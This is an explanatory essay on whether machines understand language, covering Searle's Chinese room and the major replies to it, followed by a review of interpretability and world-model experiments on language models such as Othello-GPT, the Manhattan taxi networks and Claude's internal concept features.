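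This leads back to Turing's polite convention that everyone thinks. If we extend it to people because of what they say and do, why not extend it to a computer? Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. But what understanding is affects how we can know that someone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if understanding is something extra that makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection can't have favoured it over a perfect imitation. Searle would say that we can rely on our shared biology, which seems reasonable for other humans but helps little with intelligent visitors from another planet.

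### Waving a magnet in the dark

So far, nobody has mentioned how long the man in the room would take. Someone doing a large language model's arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second, would need over 120,000 years to produce a reply of twenty word fragments. Readers who picture a man looking up symbols in a book are not picturing this calculation, so it is unclear whether they can trust their sense of what such a system would understand.

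Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, built a parallel argument to show how this kind of intuition can fail. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic of the time might have argued as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not enough by themselves for luminance.
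4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

To support premise 3, the critic asks us to imagine a man in a dark room, waving a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the man is producing electromagnetic waves. But the room is pitch-black, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be light.

The man's hand is too slow to produce visible light by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he waves the magnet once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the Moon, and extremely weak. Maxwell would be right to insist that the room contains the same kind of radiation as a lamp gives off, in a form that eyes can't detect, even though his audience would probably laugh.

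Churchland and Churchland concluded that Searle doesn't know that form is insufficient for content, even if his Chinese room makes it look that way. They agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expected programs like Schank's to fail because those programs worked so differently from brains. But they objected that Searle had treated an open scientific question as if a thought experiment could settle it.

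According to Churchland and Churchland, Searle considers speed strictly irrelevant, since a slow thinker is still a thinker. This is a good answer to supporters of strong AI, who say that running the right program is enough for understanding. A slow machine can run the same program as a fast one, so if the fast machine understands Chinese because of its program, the slow one does too.

Searle also rejected the comparison with light. Electromagnetic radiation is physical and has effects of its own, but he held that symbols as such have no physical properties, because anything can serve as a symbol. A physicist can explain how fast waves produce the effects of light, but Searle saw no similar explanation of how symbols could produce a mind. His opponents can reply that they expect the physical machine processing the symbols to produce the mind, not the symbols alone. They can also point out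 that nobody in 1864 could have fully explained light either.

### Whether slow thinking is still intelligent

Dennett gave speed a larger role in his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking". He argued that an animal or a machine isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is, unless it can work out the relevant parts of a changing situation in time to act on them. To drive intelligently, for example, a car's computer has to identify pedestrians in time to avoid hitting them.

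The philosopher Tim Maudlin denied that slowness rules out thought or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's claim is most convincing for intelligence in his practical sense, which depends on how quickly the surroundings change. If the people outside the Chinese room also took 120,000 years over each remark, the conversation would flow normally.

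The psychologist Steven Pinker used the luminous room to suggest that speed affects our willingness to use the word "understand", just as frequency affects whether we call a wave light. He may be right about how we use the word. If so, we would say that a faster computer understands and deny it of a slower one, even though both would give the same replies for the same reasons.

### A machine that looks up its replies

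In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse perfectly without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all the lines so far and sends back the next one. Block thought this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

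Block was arguing against Turing's idea that behaviour is a good enough test of intelligence. He wasn't attacking programs in general, and he had been one of the first to defend the systems reply against Searle. He thought that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its replies, and that looking them up is the wrong way.

Even for a short conversation, the table would be impossibly large. Suppose each of the judge's remarks is ten words long, and about ten different words could sensibly come next at each point. The judge then has 10¹⁰ possible remarks. The machine needs one reply for every sequence of remarks the judge might type, so two remarks require 10²⁰ replies. Eight require 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and ten require 10¹⁰⁰. A judge who types 40 words a minute could type ten such remarks in two and a half minutes.

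Block had considered this objection. He showed that good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, and for that his machine only had to be possible in principle. But no one will ever encounter one, so a judge who talks to a real machine for five minutes can be sure that it isn't using a table of this kind, as Aaronson and others have stressed.

A real machine has far less storage. A language model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so it can't have a separate entry for each possible conversation. It has to compress, using the same parts for many different conversations. To continue a story about a burnt hamburger, it might use something it has extracted from thousands of other stories about disappointed customers. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber proposed repairing Turing's test in a similar way, by requiring a machine to converse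 well without a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Compression requires the machine to exploit some structure in language or the world, but this needn't be the structure that people use. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a very compact program from the 1960s, contained almost no knowledge but kept conversations going with a small set of rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. A judge can expose tricks like these by asking hard, unexpected questions. Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations to find out what structure it has extracted.

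### The room that adds numbers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque used the argument about size against Searle in 2009. He imagined a room in which a man who can't add uses a book to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that lists every possible question would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so no such book could exist. A book of reasonable size would have to contain a method, such as adding single digits with a small table and carrying. Levesque argued that anyone who memorised this book would have learned to add.

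Searle assumed that a man could memorise the Chinese rule book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque replied that, for all we know, any book small enough to exist would teach its reader Chinese. Searle can't say what the book contains. He would be right if it were a lookup table, but such a table would be too large to fit in the room.

This reply also has a gap. The man could learn the rules for single digits as rules about shapes, with no idea that the marks stand for quantities. He would then produce correct sums without knowing that he was adding, much as Searle produces correct Chinese. Still, it would be odd to say he had learned nothing about addition, because his rules reproduce the structure of sums. For example, he would find that the order of the numbers makes no difference. "Hamburger" is a harder case, because the word stands for something outside the book, and rules about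 the word's shape don't connect it to actual hamburgers.

### Connecting words to things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so looking them up faster would not help the learner understand any of them.

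Harnad proposed that some symbols get their meaning from the senses. A learner that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can attach the words "horse" and "stripes" to them. When it then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. A limited number of words learned this way can be used to define most of the others in the dictionary.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

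In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting messages between two people, A and B, poses as B. It can manage small talk. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with praise, because B has often praised A's inventions. But when an angry bear attacks and A asks how to build a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn it.

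The story of the two islanders combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction is weak because language models have been trained on far more than two people's messages. Their training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and emergencies, and current models can give sensible advice about all three. The claim about meaning could still hold, because a model that gives good advice might have no connection to bears beyond the word "bear". To assess that claim, we need to ask what such a connection could consist of.

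### Use, feedback and sensors

Some philosophers think that meaning can come from the relations among a system's own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents a kiwi because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Many people who have never seen a kiwi know the word in roughly this way. But if none of these links led outside the system, it would be like Harnad's dictionary, which defines words only by other words.

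Other people may supply the missing connection between a language model's words and things in the world. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) have argued that a model's words may refer in the same way, since it takes them from people who use them to refer. But the model may not belong to the community. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other speakers did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything.

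In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that models can have their own connection to the world. They draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. In these theories, functions come from history. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but their function is to pump blood because that is what kept hearts in existence.

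Training can provide a history of this kind. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, people prefer this answer to "Sydney" because it is true, and training strengthens whatever produced it. Many repetitions of this process favour internal states that track facts, and Mollo and Millière conclude that such states can acquire the function of representing the world. They think that learning from text alone may also give states this function in limited areas. But people sometimes reward an answer because it sounds right, which would favour a different function.

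Mollo and Millière also argue that images and sensors are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model trained on captioned photographs might learn only which lists of numbers go with which words. This resembles Searle's answer to the robot reply, but he concluded that no program would ever be enough, while they conclude that a model with a camera also needs the right history of learning. Searle could resist their conclusion because he didn't accept that meaning consists of causes and functions. He thought a state that means something must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

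### Ability and experience

People use "understand" for both an ability and an experience. Someone who understands a proof, in the sense of ability, can explain it, apply it to a new case and notice when a step is missing. The experience is the feeling of grasping the proof. The two usually occur together, but many students have felt that they understood a proof and then failed to use it in the first exercise.

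If understanding is only an ability, the Chinese room as a whole understands Chinese, at least in conversation, because the thought experiment assumes that it answers well. It would need eyes and hands to pick out a hamburger. If understanding is an experience, good answers can't establish that the room has it, and premises about symbols don't show that the room lacks it. Searle's example is persuasive partly because the man in the room lacks both the ability and the experience. He couldn't explain the story to anyone, and nothing about it seems meaningful to him.

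Searle moved towards the second sense. In 1980 he wrote mainly about understanding, but by 2010 he was saying he had shown programs to be insufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". (Intentionality is the property of being about something.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this broader conclusion. We say that dogs and toddlers understand some words without first settling what they experience, so the link between understanding and consciousness needs a separate argument.

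Recent versions of the claim that computers only simulate a mind are mostly about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A brain is part of a body that has to regulate itself to survive, and the brain's activity can't easily be separated from its material the way a program can be separated from the computer running it. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course, but more plausible if machines become more like living things. He treats intelligence as separate from consciousness, so in his view a machine might surpass people at every task without experiencing anything.

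Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that a computer can simulate consciousness but can't have it by virtue of its program. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as 0s and 1s only because somebody has decided to divide them up that way. On this view, computation requires a mind to do the dividing, so it can't produce minds.

Searle had made a similar argument in the 1990s, claiming that even the molecules in a wall run a word processor under some interpretation. Critics such as Block and Chalmers answered that a real computer does more than match a pattern after the fact. Unlike a wall, it would have responded as the program specifies if the user had pressed a different key. The same answer works against much of Lerchner's case. People choose the labels 0 and 1, but how the chip would respond to another input is a physical fact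 that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Nobody has proved that such facts are enough for experience, or that they aren't.

A chatbot's answers about itself are not good evidence of what it understands. It has learned from text in which people argue both that machines can understand and that they can't, and developers also train such models in how to talk about themselves. In 2024, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered that it understood English words. When the questioner brought up Searle, it answered that his argument applied to systems like itself and that it didn't truly understand meaning.

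## What tests of understanding in language models have found

If understanding is an ability, researchers can test for it without relying on what a chatbot says about itself. A taxi driver who knows Manhattan, for example, has a map in her head that she uses to find her way. She uses the same knowledge to give directions, estimate a fare, or notice that a passenger has named a corner that doesn't exist, and she can find another route if the police close a street. Researchers have looked for similar signs in neural networks: an internal model of the subject that the network uses, concepts that work the same way across tasks, and success in cases unlike the training data.

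### A game board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, with each move given as one of 60 tokens. It was not given the rules or any description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and only about 0.01 per cent of its top choices were illegal. There are far too many games for it to have memorised them.

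The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from the numbers inside the network. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares, so the numbers carried information about the board, but the network might not have been using it. To test this, the researchers edited the numbers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

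*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, found that the network used a simpler code than the first probes had suggested, recording whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent rather than whether it was black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

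Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks also rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board would give them the same label. The networks tended instead to give the same label to boards that allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were different. A network can therefore represent the board well enough to play legally but make little use of it when learning a new task.

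### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network learned from random walks through the streets, and 99 per cent of its turns were legal. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from a sample of its routes included streets with physically impossible orientations.

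Occasional errors could not explain why the network's map was so inaccurate. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi off its preferred route three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could correctly identify the taxi's location from the network's internal numbers at least nine times out of ten. They then edited those numbers to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, and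 in none without the edit. The network also had a pattern that encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The bad routes occurred mainly because the network failed to track the taxi's position on this map. It stores 4,516 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

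Networks trained on more direct routes had much poorer maps. "Detours completed" refers to the test in which researchers keep forcing the taxi off its route.

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Streets recovered | Rides with no illegal turn | Detours completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
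| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The last two networks are the same size, so the difference between them comes from the training routes. A network trained only on the most direct routes has little chance to learn where the other streets lead. The 2024 conclusion was therefore wrong about the random-walk network's map but roughly right about the others. The random-walk network does have difficulty with detours, but this doesn't prove that its map is wrong, since a person with an accurate map can also get lost.

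### Orbits without gravitation

In 1609 Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which made it possible to predict the planets' positions. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. His law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law.

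Researchers trained a neural network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted orbits in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for formulas that fitted the predicted forces. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

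In these simulations, each planet responded only to its sun, so the orbits were ellipses. The network could predict them without representing any force, and its first round of training didn't reward it for representing one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law, but weak evidence that transformers can't learn such laws. People also predicted orbits with Kepler's rules for decades before anyone explained why those rules worked.

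*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data, for reasons that had remained unclear. It argues that a transformer's inductive biases influence which model of the world it learns. If so, more data of the same kind may not be enough to prevent the failure.

### Intermediate steps inside Claude

These small networks were trained only on moves, turns or coordinates. A large language model is also trained on text about Othello, Manhattan and gravity, so it might answer a question by repeating a sentence from that text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for evidence of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company.

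Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". To trace how it reached this answer, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, which are internal units that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

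The researchers then checked the result in Claude itself by suppressing the pattern for Texas and activating the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. But such features appeared in only about half of the poems they examined. They estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The study shows that Claude sometimes reasons in steps without writing them down, but it does not show how often this happens.

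### Concepts that serve many tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested larger samples. For each token in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated the internal pattern that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They could then list the words the model was ready to use at any moment, including words it never wrote.

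In one test, researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared on the list partway through the calculation, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, a similar swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

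The researchers also tested whether different tasks use the same pattern. They replaced the pattern for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This would be hard to explain if the model had memorised a separate fact for each question. But similar swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

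Some tasks didn't depend on these patterns. After reading a Spanish passage, Claude could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude answered French and Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude therefore used information about the language in at least two ways, and the edit affected only one of them.

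With the most active of these patterns removed, Claude could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that required an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write a chain of thought.

Gurnee and colleagues call this set of patterns a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that people become aware of information when it enters a shared store that many parts of the brain can use. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists known for developing the theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), in which they agreed that there were several close similarities between these patterns and the workspace the theory describes.

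The method finds only concepts that a single token can name. It also lists active concepts without showing how they relate, so the same list could describe a spider eating an ant or an ant eating a spider. Some of the failed exchanges may therefore reflect the limits of the method rather than those of Claude. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it has published the code and helped release a version for models that anyone can download.

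### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so exams can test understanding with a few well-chosen questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the same questions can be misleading for language models. A model might define a concept correctly and then misapply it in ways that no person would. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

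They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example of its own, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong. (The paper doubles its figures for judging examples, so that random guessing scores 100 per cent. These are the undoubled figures.)

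| Model | Judging examples | Producing an example | Editing an example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme, so the mistake didn't come from a consistent misunderstanding of rhyme.

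In one test of this kind of inconsistency, models produced examples and later judged them. GPT-4o's judgement disagreed with what it had set out to produce about 32 per cent of the time, compared with under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. In another test, models wrote new questions on topics they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini was inconsistent 33 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 23 per cent. Because the tests rank the two models in opposite order, neither is a reliable measure of how coherent a model's concepts are in general.

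Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tests to people. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. This is convincing for the rhyme but less so for some other tasks, such as identifying psychological biases in posts from an internet forum, where experts judged which answers were correct. Without human scores, nobody can say how much of the 28 per cent error rate is specific to machines.

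People also misapply concepts they can explain. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right, although nearly everyone can explain what "if" means.

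The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the tests on 2026 models. The rates may have fallen a great deal since then, but a related weakness persisted. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Michael Lepori and others reported in 2026 that language models can form a useful internal representation from the text they are given and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

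### Uneven understanding

The editing experiments are the best evidence that some networks build internal models and use them. They are stronger evidence than good answers alone, because a researcher can change one thing inside the network and predict what the network will do next. A program that only tracked which words tend to follow others would have no pattern for Texas that researchers could replace with California, and no single pattern for France that it used to answer several questions.

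These internal models are often partial, and a network may fail to use one where it would help. The random-walk taxi network had a good map but lost track of its position, and the orbit network learned enough to predict ellipses but not forces. Success on one task is therefore weaker evidence of success on a related task than it would be for a person. The same pattern appears in larger systems. Language models failed simple river-crossing puzzles a year before others produced new mathematical proofs. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands a subject has to test the particular uses that matter, including unfamiliar ones.

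### Why these results don't answer Searle

Searle could accept all of these findings. In his Chinese room argument, he already assumes that the program answers perfectly, and he sets no limit on how the rule book is organised. If the man in the room did Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, some of the numbers on his scratch paper would encode the board, and a researcher could change the move he passes out by altering them. The man would still not know he was playing a game. Searle also imagined a copy of a brain built from water pipes. It would have all the internal structure that these experiments could reveal, yet he denied that it understood anything.

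The findings matter more to philosophers who think that a system represents something by having the right structure and using it. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk taxi network meets both conditions, since its internal map has the same structure as the streets and it uses the map to choose its turns. If those conditions are enough, the network represents Manhattan, though it may understand very little about the city. Searle would deny that they are enough, because he also required a link to consciousness, which these experiments don't test for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise acknowledges that its results don't show whether Claude feels anything.
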